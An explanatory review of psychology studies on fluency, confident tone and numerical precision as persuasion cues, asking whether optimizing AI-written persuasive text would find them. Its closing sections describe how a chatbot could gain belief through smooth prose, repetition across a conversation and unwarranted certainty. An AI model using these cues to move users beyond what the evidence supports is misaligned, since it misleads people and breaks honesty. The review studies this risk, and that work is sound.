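# Fluency, confident tone and precise numbers in AI persuasion: how much they add, and whether optimization would find them

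## What are fluency, confident tone and numerical precision?

Processing fluency, expressed confidence and numerical precision can affect whether people believe a message, separately from the reasons it offers. Psychologists call such features of a message or its source cues, and they studied all three long before computers wrote persuasive text. Processing fluency is how easy information feels to take in. Expressed confidence is how sure the speaker sounds. Numerical precision is how finely the speaker states a figure, so "5.3%" is more precise than "about 5%", whichever is right.

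Anyone with access to a language model can have it write hundreds of versions of a message, measure which ones persuade people, and keep or reinforce the most successful. This process, a persuasion optimizer, might produce fluent, confident, precise-sounding text well before it produces better arguments. That depends on how much each cue adds to belief, and how much a better argument or a few more facts would add instead.

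### One claim in several wordings

In an invented example, researchers compare schools that run a meal programme with similar schools that do not, and find attendance 5.3% higher in the schools with meals, with a margin of error from about 1% to about 10%. A writer reporting this result can change the fluency, the confidence of the tone or the precision of the numbers one at a time.

| Cue | Weaker version | Stronger version |
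|---|---|---|
| Fluency | "Attendance, as regards the programme whereby schools give meals, rose, the programme being the cause, by about 5%." | "The school meal programme raised attendance by about 5%." |
| Confidence | "The school meal programme may have raised attendance by about 5%, though this is uncertain." | "The school meal programme definitely raised attendance by about 5%." |
| Precision | "The school meal programme raised attendance by about 5%." | "The school meal programme raised attendance by 5.3%." |

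Every version rests on the same evidence, but only the fluency rewrite leaves the claim unchanged. The confidence and precision rows change its meaning slightly. "Definitely raised" commits the writer to more than "may have raised" does, and "5.3%" excludes 4.9%, which "about 5%" allows. Readers can reasonably treat certainty or a decimal place as information when the evidence supports it, but the margin of error here is too wide to support either. For confidence and precision, "the same content" can therefore mean only the same evidence and the same basic conclusion.

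### How the cues differ from style, accuracy and numbers

*Of fluency, beauty, and truth* (Schwarz, 2018) describes the usual division of fluency into perceptual and conceptual. Perceptual fluency comes from a text's appearance or sound, such as the contrast between print and page, a legible font or a familiar accent. Conceptual fluency comes from the text's meaning, and depends on how complex the message is, whether it fits its context, and whether the reader already knows enough to follow it. Earlier exposure increases both, so experimenters often produce fluency by repeating a statement. The best-known result of this method is the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before.

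Good style overlaps with fluency, but fluency also depends on the reader and the conditions of reading. A well-written sentence can be hard to read for someone who is tired or who sees it in pale grey type. Readers notice that something is hard but are poor at noticing why. Schwarz reports that people who read exercise instructions in a difficult font expected the exercise itself to be difficult.

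Schwarz and colleagues (2021) distinguish difficulty that comes from the argument itself, for instance because it is new to the reader, from difficulty that comes from a bad font. Only the first kind is informative about the argument. If readers realize that the font is the cause, the difficulty no longer affects their judgment.

How confident a speaker sounds is separate from how accurate they are. Suppose two people each make ten claims and get seven right, but one says "certainly" every time and the other says "about 70% likely". They are equally accurate, but only the second is well calibrated, meaning that how sure they sound matches how often they are right. Listeners do not always prefer the better-calibrated speaker. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) showed college students two fictional financial advisers who judged how likely various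 stocks were to rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident, and in all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. Psychologists call this the confidence heuristic, which means taking a speaker's expressed certainty as a sign that the speaker is right.

Precision, too, is independent of accuracy. If the meal programme raised attendance by 4.8%, "about 5%" is correct and "5.3%" is wrong. Making a number more precise also differs from adding one. Changing "raised attendance" to "raised attendance by about 5%" adds a new claim that somebody could check, whereas changing "about 5%" to "5.3%" only sharpens that claim. A speaker can also make the same quantity seem more precise by switching units. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, found that people consider an estimate more precise, and trust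 it more, when it is given in finer units.

Their explanation rests on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which listeners assume that a cooperative speaker gives only as much detail as the purpose requires and says only what they know to be accurate. A listener who assumes this will infer from a decimal place that the speaker knows the number that precisely and had a reason to include it.

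### Three senses of "cheap"

Cues like these are often called "cheap", which can mean several things. A cue may be easy to produce. Deleting "may have" takes a second, while running another study of school meals takes a year. It may also have no tie to truth, so that a speaker can attach it to a false claim as easily as to a true one. Or it may be easy to discover, so that a search process that tries variations and keeps the highest-scoring ones would find it early.

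How easy a cue is to produce is, on its own, a poor guide to whether it is tied to truth and to what an optimizer would find first. Professional typesetting costs money but has no bearing on whether the text is right. Quoting an official statistic takes seconds, but anyone can look it up, so a false quotation carries some risk. Human speakers who sound sure may be right more often than those who do not, though this link may weaken when a machine does the writing. An edit that is trivial to make can still be slow to discover if it moves readers so little that the noise in their answers hides the effect.

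### Cues and scrutiny

How much a cue moves a reader depends partly on how hard the reader is thinking. The standard account is the elaboration likelihood model of the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, who use "elaboration" to mean thinking about the issue and the relevant arguments. O'Keefe's *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion* describes the model's two routes to persuasion. A reader who elaborates a lot follows the "central route", where persuasion depends on whether the message prompts mostly favourable thoughts, which in turn depends on the reader's existing leanings and the quality of the arguments. A reader who elaborates little follows the "peripheral route" and relies on simple rules, such as that credible people can be trusted. Personal relevance and a taste for thinking raise elaboration, while distraction and ignorance of the subject lower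 it. A parent whose child eats the school meals would probably notice that the margin of error is enormous, while somebody scrolling past on a phone would probably notice only that the writer sounded sure.

The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and most persuasion happens somewhere between them. In Petty and Cacioppo's model, arguments count for more and cues for less as elaboration rises, so close attention gives readers some protection against a confident tone. O'Keefe notes that a rival account, Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, allows arguments and cues to add together or interact when both are present. On that model, a confident tone might still influence a reader who has weighed every argument. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) went further and argued for a single route to persuasion instead of two.

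Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *Intricacies of the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, accept that some variables serve as peripheral cues in one context and change how people process information in another. Fluency may well be one of them. Schwarz and colleagues point out that difficult text can warn readers that something is wrong and so make them read more closely, which might help a strong argument and expose a weak one. They also describe how ease could affect careful thinkers, who may place more confidence in thoughts that came to them easily.

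Argument quality means how well the reasons and evidence in a message support its conclusion, but many experimenters measure it only by asking readers how convincing they find the arguments. Coherent material is easier to process than contradictory material, and people use that ease as a sign of coherence. Smoother wording could therefore raise ratings of "argument quality" without changing the argument.

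### What the studies measure

Researchers use the word "persuasion" for quite different measurements. For the school meal claim they might record any of these:

- how true the reader rates the sentence
- how knowledgeable or trustworthy the reader judges its writer to be
- how far the reader takes the writer's advice: someone who first guessed a 2% effect, then read "5.3%" and revised the guess to 4%, has moved about three-fifths of the way
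- what the reader estimates about something related, such as the programme's effect in a neighbouring town
- what the reader remembers of the figure a few minutes later
- whether the reader's attitude changes, say towards paying for school meals out of taxes
- what the reader does, such as signing a petition or giving money.

An effect on one of these may not carry over to the next. A reader may accept that the programme raised attendance by 5.3%, consider the writer an expert, and still oppose the programme because of its cost. Students who preferred the overconfident financial adviser were choosing between people, which is a different decision from putting money into a stock.

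In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) asked readers to recall approximate values from news stories that gave either precise or round figures. Readers given round figures came closer to the precise values than readers given the precise values. So even if an exact figure makes a story more credible, readers may remember the quantity less accurately. In *The Divided Tribes of Fluency*, Wänke and Undorf (2024) report that conceptual fluency affected judgments of truth more than perceptual fluency did, and that the reverse held for judgments of beauty. They dispute a long-standing view that all sources of ease have much the same effects. If they are right, showing that a clear font makes a page more attractive does little to show that it makes the page more believable.

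Schwarz and colleagues note that fluency has more influence in experiments where each person sees easy and difficult items one after another than in those where each person sees only one kind, because people respond more to changes in ease than to a steady level of it. Someone reading a single leaflet or chatting with a single assistant is usually closer to the second case.

### Reading the size of an effect

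Most experimental studies report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. For example, in *The power of precise numbers* (Zhang and Schwarz, 2013), online participants saw what a retailer charged for a DVD drive and estimated what the retailer had paid for it. Participants who saw a price of $30 guessed, on average, $8.20 less than that, while those who saw $29.75 guessed only $4.70 less. Estimates were therefore $3.50 closer to the price when it was precise. The two groups' standard deviations were $5.00 and $3.40, which combine to about $4.28, and dividing $3.50 by this gives d = 0.82. When a computer program supplied the price as an average over several shops, precision made no reliable difference (d = 0.1).

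d is more intuitive when converted to the probability that a random person from the treated group would score higher than a random person from the control group, which Kim and colleagues (2022) call the probability of superiority. With no effect, it is 50%. If answers in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, it equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve lying below a given value. The last column below gives the approximate number of people an experimenter needs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

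| d | Treated person scores higher | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 54% | 930 |
| 0.28 | 58% | 200 |
| 0.50 | 64% | 64 |
| 0.82 | 72% | 24 |

Cohen roughly labeled a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Height is an example of an obvious difference. *CL*, a teaching note on a 1992 proposal by McGraw and Wong, uses figures for young American adults in which a random man is taller than a random woman 92% of the time, which is a d of about 2. No effect in the table is close to that size. A figure of 54% describes two overlapping distributions, one shifted very slightly from the other. It does not mean that the message persuaded 54% of its readers, or 4% of them.

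The last column also helps readers judge how far to trust a large d. Zhang and Schwarz divided 112 people among four conditions, about 28 in each. With groups of that size, a measured d of 0.82 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.4.

Experiments on political persuasion more often report percentage points. Participants rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, and if the control group averages 50 and the treated group 53, the effect is 3 percentage points. That average could come from everyone moving by 3 points, or from one person in ten moving by 30 and the rest not moving. Dividing the effect by the standard deviation gives d. If the standard deviation is 25, which is plausible for such a scale, an effect of 3 points is a d of 0.12.

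Percentage points are commonly confused with percentages. If the share of pupils present on a given day goes from 80% to 84%, attendance has risen by 4 percentage points, or 5%. Another common confusion is over what the points measure. "3 points" may mean a slight average shift in opinion in one paper and, in another, that three in every hundred people changed sides.

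## Does text that is easy to process seem truer?

People tend to believe statements more when they are easy to process, but the size of the effect depends on what makes them easy. Repeating a statement raises its rated truth by a little over a third of a standard deviation. Printing it in a more legible colour has a much smaller effect, which a recent study failed to reproduce. Most of these experiments also mixed easy and difficult statements, and the advantage often disappears when every statement is equally easy.

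### From ease to belief

The standard explanation is that readers mistake ease of processing for a sign of truth. Suppose a reader who knows nothing about Osorno sees the sentence "Osorno is in Chile" twice in one week. The second time, she takes it in more easily, and it sounds faintly right to her. She does not notice that the ease comes from having read the sentence before, so when she has to decide whether it is true, she treats the ease as a sign that it fits what she knows. Psychologists call this mistake misattribution. On Schwarz's account, ease from any incidental source, such as a clear typeface, can have the same effect.

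The last step may be a habit people learn from experience. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) explains that fluency and truth often go together in everyday life, so people learn to treat fluency as a sign of truth. If so, they should also be able to learn the opposite. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of this by the psychologist Christian Unkelbach. He first gave people statements in which the legible ones were false and the hard-to-read ones were true. They then judged a mixture of repeated and new statements, and rated the repeated ones as less likely to be true, the reverse of the usual result. But in a later experiment by Silva and colleagues, where the test varied both legibility and repetition, people applied the reversed rule only to legibility and still treated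 repetition as a sign of truth, so they could apparently tell the two kinds of ease apart.

According to a rival explanation, the referential theory, people judge a statement true if the concepts it activates are linked coherently in memory, and repetition strengthens those links. Unkelbach and Rom (2017) found some support for this by showing people "Othello was the last opera of Verdi" and later "Falstaff was the last opera of Verdi". The first sentence made people respond to the second one faster but believe it less, whereas ease alone should have made them believe it more. Vogel and colleagues reply that response times reflect both how easy a sentence is to see and how easy it is to understand, and that conceptual fluency means fitting a statement into existing knowledge.

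Both theories predict that repeating a claim makes it more believable. Their predictions differ more for purely visual changes. Printing a claim in a legible colour adds no links in memory, so if the referential theory is the full explanation, the colour should not make the claim more believable.

### Colour contrast

In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) asked 229 undergraduates to judge whether 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" were true. Half were about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. The statements appeared on a white background, some in blue or red, which are easy to read, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. Participants judged the hard-to-read statements true about as often as chance, and the easy-to-read ones more often. The effect was small (d = 0.13).

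Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) suspected that people respond less to legibility itself than to a change in it. In their experiment, summarized by Wänke and Hansen (2015), participants judged a high-contrast or low-contrast statement after a series of others with either the same contrast or a different one. High-contrast statements seemed truer than low-contrast ones only when the contrast had just changed.

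Aktepe and Heck (2025), in *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments*, tried to reproduce this in two online experiments, one of them preregistered. They varied how many statements in a row had the same contrast, and in one condition participants first calibrated the colours on their screens. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, so the colours had made reading easier, but they did not judge those statements truer, whether or not the contrast had just changed. After a meta-analysis of their results and the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

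This failure is more informative than most because participants read one kind of statement faster than the other but did not believe it more. If they had read both equally fast, the colours might have been too similar to affect how easy the statements were to read.

### Repetition

The evidence for repetition is much stronger. In a typical experiment, participants read a list of trivia statements that few people would know to be true or false. Later they rate the truth of statements in a second list, usually half repeated and half new. Researchers calculate the illusory truth effect either within items, by comparing ratings of the same statements before and after repetition, or between items, by comparing ratings of repeated and new statements.

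Dechêne and colleagues (2010) pooled 51 studies and estimated the size of the illusory truth effect at d = 0.39 within items and 0.50 between items. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, question these figures because calculating d requires a standard deviation, and 23 of the 51 studies did not report one. Dechêne and colleagues estimated the missing values from the studies that did, which may be more careful than the rest and so have less noise and larger values of d. Henderson and colleagues concluded that a valid meta-analysis of the whole literature was impossible, and catalogued its 181 studies instead.

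Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) attempted a meta-analysis anyway in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, using 366 effects from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They too had to fill in many missing values, so they checked how much the result changed when they used different ones. The overall estimate ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 in Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples.

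They also corrected for small-study effects. Small studies give noisy results, and if journals prefer significant findings, the small studies that get published will tend to be the ones that happened to find large effects. Ye and colleagues note that 96% of studies on illusory truth report a significant result, and in their own data the noisier studies did show larger effects. They used a correction called PEESE, which in its simplest form fits the equation

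g = b₀ + b₁ × SE²

where SE is the standard error of each estimate, a measure of its noise. The corrected effect is b₀, the value the equation predicts for a study with no noise at all. This came to 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. So the effect survives the correction, though it varies a lot from one kind of experiment to another.

| Kind of experiment | g | 95% interval | Number of effects |
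|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia and similar statements | 0.41 | 0.33 to 0.48 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 0.01 to 0.34 | 43 |
| Participants first read the statements passively | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 | 73 |
| Participants judged truth at first reading | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 | 78 |
| No sign of truth or falsity at first reading | 0.43 | 0.36 to 0.50 | 287 |
| Signs at first reading that the statement was false | −0.18 | −0.33 to −0.03 | 40 |

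Repetition seems to increase belief in a statement much less when people ask themselves whether it is true as they first read it. When something indicates that a particular statement is false, such as feedback or an unreliable source, repetition on average makes the statement less believable. General warnings that some statements may be false made no reliable difference to the effect of repetition. Whether the statements were actually true made no reliable difference either, so repetition can help a false claim about as much as a true one.

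Hassan and Barber found that perceived truth rose with the number of repetitions, in one experiment that showed people statements up to 9 times and another that showed them up to 27 times. Henderson (2021), in *Dispelling illusions of truth*, tested people immediately and after a day, a week and a month, and found that the effect of repetition shrank as the delay grew. Ye and colleagues found no steady decline across the literature, but their lowest estimate, 0.25, was for delays of more than a week.

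TED, an open database of studies on the illusory truth effect, has an illustrative meta-analysis on its website that gives a much larger g of 0.70. The database holds 778,741 individual trials from 56 studies with 12,002 participants. The meta-analysis covers only studies with openly available trial data and does not correct for small-study effects, so 0.37 is the better estimate of the average effect.

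Neither figure measures how much repetition changes belief in a single claim. Participants in the TED studies each judged an average of 63 statements, and the meta-analysis compared their average ratings. Averaging removes much of the noise in individual answers, which makes the standard deviation smaller and g larger.

According to the TED site's model, a typical participant in experiments with true-or-false answers would call a typical new statement true about 50% of the time and a repeated one about 65% of the time. On rating scales, repetition moved answers towards "true" by an average of 8% of the scale's length. The effect varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 10% of the scale. If these differences follow a bell curve, repetition either has no effect on about one person in five or makes them more doubtful.

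### Wording

A writer can also make a claim easier to process by choosing different words. Earlier research suggested that people find concrete wording ("the dog bit the postman") truer than more abstract wording ("the dog was aggressive towards the postman"). Henderson's thesis includes an attempt to replicate this result with Frédéric Vallée-Tourangeau and Daniel Simons, first published in 2019. They preregistered the study and had help from Jochim Hansen, the first author of the original study, which makes it less likely that they misunderstood the method. They decided in advance on the smallest effect they would consider interesting, and found no effect larger than that in two experiments.

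Henderson concludes that there is considerable reason to doubt that concrete wording makes statements seem truer, and some reason to be sceptical of other effects that rest on subtle changes. One of these may be the finding by McGlone and Tofighbakhsh (2000) that people consider aphorisms truer when they rhyme. A plausible explanation is that rhymes are easier to process, but a rhyme also makes a sentence sound like a proverb, and people may trust proverbs because they assume that generations of others have found them useful.

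Repeating a claim makes it seem truer even when the wording changes. Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.63 when the repetition kept only the meaning of the original statement, and at 0.36 when it was word for word. The first estimate rests on only 16 effects and the difference is not statistically reliable, but there is no sign that paraphrasing weakens the effect.

### Ease of seeing and ease of understanding

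Repetition and colour contrast might affect judgements of truth differently because people treat conceptual fluency as better evidence of truth than perceptual fluency. Vogel and colleagues tested this by varying both at once. They first showed participants a list of trivia statements, such as "The second of Gulliver's travels led to Brobdingnag". Participants later saw paraphrases of those statements, mixed with new ones, in a different font, so that only the meaning of the paraphrases was familiar. Half the statements had high contrast with the background and half had very low contrast.

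In the first experiment, 264 people rated either how true or how pretty each statement was, on a six-point scale. People rating prettiness might have stopped reading the statements, so in the second experiment 102 participants saw each one for five seconds before learning which question to answer. The table shows how many points each kind of ease added to the ratings.

| Rating | Experiment | Familiar rather than new meaning | High rather than low contrast |
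|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Truth | 2 | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Beauty | 1 | no reliable effect | 1.00 |
| Beauty | 2 | 0.16 | 1.28 |

Vogel and colleagues found that high contrast slightly increased how true statements seemed, whereas Aktepe and Heck found no such effect. In Vogel and colleagues' results, familiar meaning increased judgments of truth more than three times as much as high contrast did, but contrast had a far larger effect on judgments of beauty.

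A reviewer of Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis objects, in the published *Peer Review File*, to drawing general conclusions from comparisons like this. Nobody had checked whether repetition and contrast made the statements feel equally easy to process. Repetition may have made them feel easier, in which case the results don't show which type of ease matters more. The beauty ratings partly answer this objection, since they show that the contrast manipulation was strong enough to move one kind of judgment by a full point. But people may find pale text on a pale background ugly whether or not it is hard to read. The experiments better support the narrower conclusion that a writer who wants to be believed gains more from restating a claim than from making it easier to see.

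Vogel and colleagues also suggest that colour contrast may matter most when people have no better cue. Most experiments on contrast varied no other source of ease. Readers outside the laboratory usually have several cues and may ignore the less useful ones, so those experiments could overstate how much legibility matters in ordinary reading.

### Easier than what?

According to Wänke and Hansen, people respond more to a change in ease of processing than to a steady level of it because changes are easier to notice and more likely to mean that something in the situation is different. Something that is easier or harder to process than a person expected can have the same effect.

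An experiment by Whittlesea and Williams (1998) shows how expectations affect whether a word seems familiar. People read real and invented words aloud and said which they had seen earlier in the experiment. Some of the invented words, such as "phrawg", looked strange but sounded like real ones. People wrongly recognized these more often than ordinary words, even though they took longer to process them. "Phrawg" is harder to read than "bottle", but much easier than its spelling leads people to expect.

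*Truthiness and Falsiness of Trivia Claims Depend on Judgmental Contexts* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2015) is the most thorough test with judgments of truth. People judged difficult claims, such as that macadamia nuts are in the same evolutionary family as peaches. Claims appeared with a related photo that gave no evidence either way (macadamia nuts, for example), an unrelated photo (such as a trash can), or no photo. Newman and colleagues suggest that a related photo brings relevant ideas to mind more easily, and may also help people invent reasons to agree. One pilot participant decided the macadamia claim was true because the nuts looked a bit like peaches.

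Most of the experiments used much the same claims and photos, and differed mainly in which combinations each person saw. The table shows how much a related photo changed people's general tendency to answer "true", compared with no photo.

| What each person saw | Experiments | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with related photos, unrelated photos and no photo | 1–3 | 0.16 | 0.09 to 0.23 |
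| Claims with one kind of photo and with no photo | 5–6 | 0.17 | 0.10 to 0.25 |
| Only one kind of claim | 7–8 | −0.02 | −0.11 to 0.07 |

An effect of 0.16 would raise the share of claims that someone calls "true" from 50% to about 56%. The effect disappeared when each person saw only one kind of claim. Experiments that compare separate groups are less sensitive, but that probably doesn't fully explain the result, because each group had about 100 people and the interval for the last two experiments lies entirely below the intervals for the others. The result is also evidence against the idea that photos work only by helping people invent reasons, since people who saw a photo with every claim had just as much material to invent reasons from.

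Unrelated photos fit the same pattern. They made claims seem less true to people who also saw claims without photos, but had no reliable effect on people who saw an unrelated photo with every claim.

The same seems to apply to repetition. Wänke and Hansen report an experiment by Dechêne and colleagues (2009) in which repeated statements seemed truer when mixed with new ones, but not when every statement was a repeat. The meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues is inconclusive on this point. It estimates the effect at 0.38 when each person sees both repeated and new statements and at 0.17 when different people see each kind, but the second estimate is based on only five effects and has an interval of −0.28 to 0.61.

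### A chatbot whose prose is always smooth

Most of these experiments used isolated trivia statements, and few resemble a conversation. If their results carry over, a chatbot that always writes smoothly should gain less from doing so than the usual fluency experiments suggest, because its user is like a participant who sees a photo with every claim.

That user may still compare the answer with other things they have read. Someone who spends the day reading badly written emails might find a chatbot's first few answers surprisingly easy to read, and so a little more believable, but this effect should fade as they get used to it. It might last longer on a social media feed, where smooth machine-written posts appear among clumsier posts by people. A person comparing a smooth and an awkward answer to the same question would also notice the difference, so smoothness could have more effect in a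 side-by-side test than on a user who sees only one answer.

Repetition is different because a chatbot can use it to create the contrast within a single conversation. A claim that it makes in its first answer, rephrases in the third and relies on in the fifth will be easier to process than the new claims around it, however smooth the prose is. The experiments on paraphrase suggest that rewording the claim would not remove this advantage, and the user may not notice the repetition. They would be better protected if they had considered whether the claim was true when they first read it.

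## Does sounding confident persuade?

People who sound sure usually persuade others slightly more than people who sound unsure, as long as nobody can easily check whether they are right. In one large experiment on wording, the advantage averaged about a fifth of a standard deviation. When listeners catch a confident speaker in a mistake, they tend to find that speaker less credible than an unsure one who made the same mistake. Advisers get lower ratings when they say they are "not sure", but giving a probability or a range seems to lower their ratings little or not at all.

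### Two predictions

Psychologists have made two predictions about overconfident speakers. The first is that they gain credibility because listeners take certainty as a sign of accuracy, a shortcut called the confidence heuristic. Under the calibration hypothesis, listeners compare how sure a speaker sounded with how often the speaker was right, so overconfident speakers lose credibility once their errors show. Under both theories, people should believe a confident stranger whose claims they cannot check, but the predictions differ when listeners can see the speaker's past accuracy.

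Students in Price and Stone's experiments preferred an overconfident financial adviser to a less confident one, even though they could see the overconfident adviser's record. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone explain that students seemed to assume a more confident adviser knows more and gets more calls right. The second assumption was false. As Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) describe the design in *Cheap talk and credibility*, both advisers called every stock in the same direction and were right about 18 of the 24, but the overconfident one added 15 percentage points to each forecast, saying "80%" where the other said "65%".

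Overconfidence is hard to notice in a record like this. To someone who compares the advisers one stock at a time, "80%" will look better than "65%" whenever the call was right, which was three times out of four. To detect the overconfidence, they would have to collect all the forecasts of 80% and count how many came true.

In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues made the errors much easier to see. According to Jarrett's summary, *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (2007), 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or admitted to being uncertain, and in half the versions the witness got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when there was no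 error, but less credible when there was.

Each version had only about 12 students, so the experiment could detect only a very large effect, but a second experiment with 103 people had a similar result. Participants read conflicting testimony from two witnesses to a car accident and at first believed the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unsure witness more credible.

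To reconcile the two predictions, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney proposed that people assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy until they get evidence about how well the speaker's confidence matches the facts, and then go by that evidence. Using that evidence takes some sophistication. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six judged speakers by their confidence and by their accuracy, but only adults also considered whether the two matched.

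### When listeners can check

To test when people punish overconfidence, Sah and colleagues varied how easily participants could discover an adviser's errors. The participants, most of them students, estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. They then saw advice such as "Your advisor is 65% confident that the person's weight is between 90–99 lbs", and could revise their estimates. Better estimates earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes. The confident advisers, who were fictional like the rest, claimed to be about 95% sure on average, and the unsure ones about 30%. Within each group, some advisers were always right and others always wrong.

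In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. At the end they rated their adviser's credibility on a five-point scale.

| Adviser | Confident | Unsure |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Wrong every time | 2.23 | 2.84 |

These ratings support the calibration hypothesis. But Sah and colleagues also measured how far participants moved from their first estimate towards the adviser's. Participants moved 84% of the way for accurate advisers and 54% for inaccurate ones. The adviser's confidence made no reliable difference, so overconfidence damaged the adviser's reputation without measurably reducing their influence.

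In the second study, 377 participants got free feedback, no feedback, or the chance to buy feedback for one lottery ticket per photograph. The table shows how far they moved towards the advice on average, across accurate and inaccurate advisers.

| Feedback | Confident adviser | Unsure adviser | Reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 72% | 63% | No |
| None | 93% | 60% | Yes |
| For sale | 77% | 54% | Yes |

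When participants got no feedback, the reported statistics imply that confidence had an effect of about d = 0.5, with a wide margin of error (roughly 0.2 to 0.9). These participants followed inaccurate advisers as much as accurate ones. They knew that their adviser had seen a full-body picture, and it is reasonable to give more weight to a better-informed person who is 95% sure than to one who is 30% sure. They could not have known that the experimenters had made confidence unrelated to accuracy.

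Participants were also more influenced than their ratings suggest, so someone who rates a source as only fairly credible may still accept nearly everything it tells them. Participants rated the credibility of a confident, accurate adviser at 4.41 when they could see the adviser's record and 3.54 when they could not, but they moved about equally far towards the advice in both cases.

Confidence also made people less likely to check the advice. When feedback was for sale, 53% of participants with an unsure adviser bought it at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Feedback cost half of the most they could earn on a photograph, and few bought it often. Confident advisers had about twice as much influence as unsure ones on participants who never bought feedback, but confidence made no difference among buyers. However, participants chose whether to buy, so the buyers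 may have been more sceptical from the start.

If these results generalize, the penalty for overconfidence depends on someone finding the errors, and sounding sure makes people less likely to look for them. Outside the laboratory, feedback is often late, vague or absent. Sah and colleagues cite political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are hard to score. Most readers of a chatbot's answer have similar trouble checking whether it is right.

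### Pairs with unequal evidence

In these experiments, the experimenters made confidence unrelated to accuracy, but in ordinary conversation people often sound sure because they know something. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018), in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, tested whether such confidence lets a better-informed person guide a worse-informed one when both want the same outcome. The idea comes from a mathematical model by Thomas and McFadyen, in which people who share the same interests and express confidence in proportion to their evidence do best by following whoever is surer.

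In the first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a suspect from nine photographs. Each student had a computer-generated face that the other could not see. One face was a good likeness of the suspect, and the other resembled nobody in particular. The pair could talk for up to two minutes and then chose separately. Each student earned 40p if both picked the suspect, 20p if both picked the same wrong photograph, and nothing if they disagreed.

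Students with the poor likeness chose the right face 60% of the time. In a pilot study, people who worked alone with the same likenesses had chosen it only 7% of the time, so the conversation clearly helped. But students had compared ears, eyebrows and earrings at length, so they may have responded to their partner's reasons as much as to their partner's confidence.

Pulford and colleagues therefore switched to a task that left little to argue about. In the second experiment, 82 students, working in pairs, judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a target shape. Without the students knowing, one member of each pair was shown a target close in size to one of the shapes, and the other was shown a target midway between them. Both students chose the right shape in 86% of trials and the wrong one in 8%, and they disagreed in the remaining 6%.

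Pulford and colleagues compare the 86% with the 8% and report a d of 3.9, an enormous effect that greatly overstates what confidence adds. In a pilot study, people working alone chose the right shape 90.5% of the time with good evidence and 53% with poor evidence. At these rates, if one person had good evidence and the other poor, both would choose the right shape about 48% of the time without talking, and both would choose the wrong one about 4% of the time. Conversation raised the 48% to 86%, which is still a large improvement. But Pulford and colleagues varied the evidence and only measured confidence, so even this improvement doesn't show how much sounding sure would help someone with no better evidence.

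### Why text was enough

In their third experiment, Pulford and colleagues had some pairs talk face to face and others use instant messaging from separate rooms. They expected the messaging pairs to do worse, because facial expression, gesture and tone of voice help to convey confidence. With 39 pairs, they found no reliable difference. Overall, students with strong evidence persuaded their partners in 85% of trials.

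One reason is probably that the task required little communication. A student had to convey which shape looked closer and roughly how sure they were, and a few typed words can do both. Many conversations consisted of one person suggesting "A?" and the other agreeing. The messaging pairs seldom discussed their confidence explicitly, but when they did, they tended to use numbers.

Another reason is that text preserves the order in which people speak. Students with strong evidence suggested an answer first in 73% of trials. Those with weak evidence more often opened with a question such as "So which one do you think?" Students who suggested an answer first more often also prevailed more often, with a correlation of about 0.4 whether their evidence was strong or weak. Speaking first without giving an answer was not reliably related to persuasion.

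Nobody was assigned to answer first, so the correlation does not prove that answering first persuades people. The payments also gave students a reason to agree with each other, so it made sense to go along with the first answer even without believing it. The experiment shows that two people can use text alone to coordinate on the better-informed person's choice, but it is weaker evidence that confident text changes beliefs.

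Style may also substitute for knowledge. Among students with weak evidence, those with more dominant and less open personalities persuaded their partners more often. Personality made no reliable difference among students with strong evidence. Pulford and colleagues tested several traits in a fairly small sample, so this result needs replication.

### How much does confident wording add?

To isolate the effect of wording, researchers need to give people the same message with different degrees of certainty. Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) did this with a restaurant recommendation and found that reviewers without expertise were more persuasive when they sounded certain, but experts were more persuasive when they sounded unsure. This is supposedly because people don't expect experts to sound unsure, so they take more interest when one does.

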